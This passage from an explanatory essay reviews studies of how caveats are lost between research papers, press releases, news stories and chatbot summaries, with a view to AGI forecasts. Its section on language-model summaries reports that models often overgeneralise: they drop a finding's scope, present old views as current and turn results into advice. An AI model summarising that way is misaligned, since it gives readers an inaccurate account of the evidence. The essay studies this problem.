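These three cases show how hedges disappear but not how often, because each was chosen for having lost one. The best measurements come from studies of health and science news.

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the research papers they described and with 668 news stories. They looked for three kinds of claim that went beyond the papers.

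| Exaggerated claim | Share of press releases | Share of news stories when the press release exaggerated | Share of news stories when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| One thing causes another, when the study found only a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| A result in animals applies to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration therefore appeared before any journalist got involved, as with the panel's 23%. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Everyone may be tempted to overstate certain findings.

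*Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (Pei and Jurgens, 2021) is more favourable to journalists. It found that news stories did not generally make scientific findings sound more certain than paper abstracts did. Pei and Jurgens collected human ratings of how certain 2,167 findings sounded, trained a language model on the ratings, and used it to compare about 431,000 findings from news stories and abstracts. They also found that hedging words account for only part of how certain a sentence sounds, so counting how often "may" disappears is a poor way to measure lost uncertainty.

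Both results can be right, because Sumner and colleagues checked whether a claim's content had changed, while Pei and Jurgens measured its tone. "AGI by 2034" sounds no more certain than "superintelligence by 2034", but it is a different forecast. Measuring tone alone would miss most of the errors in the Kokotajlo story.

### When a language model writes the summary

Many people now ask a chatbot to summarise reports. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific abstracts and articles. They counted a summary as overgeneralised if it dropped a limit on who or what a result applied to, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a description into a recommendation. For example, "the treatment was effective in this group" might become "the treatment is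 effective".

Some language models, including DeepSeek and ChatGPT-4o, overgeneralised in 26–73% of their summaries. Model-written summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to contain broad generalisations. Asking the models to be accurate didn't solve the problem, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

The change of tense matters most for AGI forecasts. A retelling that turns "in January 2026 he expected" into "he expects" can present a view that is a year or more old as current, and forecasters have changed their minds several times in less than that. The study didn't test forecasts, and AI developers have since replaced the models it tested, so its percentages may not apply to current ones. More recently, RAND's reviewers had to correct overconfident drafts, and Epoch AI's October test produced inflated write-ups. These examples suggest that the problem hasn't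 gone away, but they don't show how often it occurs in summaries.

### Do caveats put people off?

Writers may cut hedges because they expect an uncertain story to attract less attention, but in the 2014 study, exaggerated press releases got little or no extra coverage. A 2016 follow-up by Sumner and colleagues, *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, added press releases from journals to the university data, for a total of 996. Journalists were no less likely to cover releases with caveats. The odds that a news story included a caveat were more than nine times as high when the press release had one.

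For *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), Adams and colleagues randomly assigned 312 press releases from nine press offices to different treatments, including matching the headline to the strength of the evidence and adding an explicit caveat about cause and effect. They found no evidence that either change reduced coverage. Press offices didn't always follow the instructions, so the benefits for news stories were clearer when the researchers compared press releases by what they actually contained. About a fifth of the news stories repeated a caveat when the press release had one, and almost none included one otherwise.

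All three studies covered health research, where editors may be more used to caveats than in stories about superintelligence. They also measured whether journalists picked up a story, not whether readers finished it. The closest evidence on readers comes from the advice experiments, in which people followed a forecast at least as readily when it came with a range as when it didn't.
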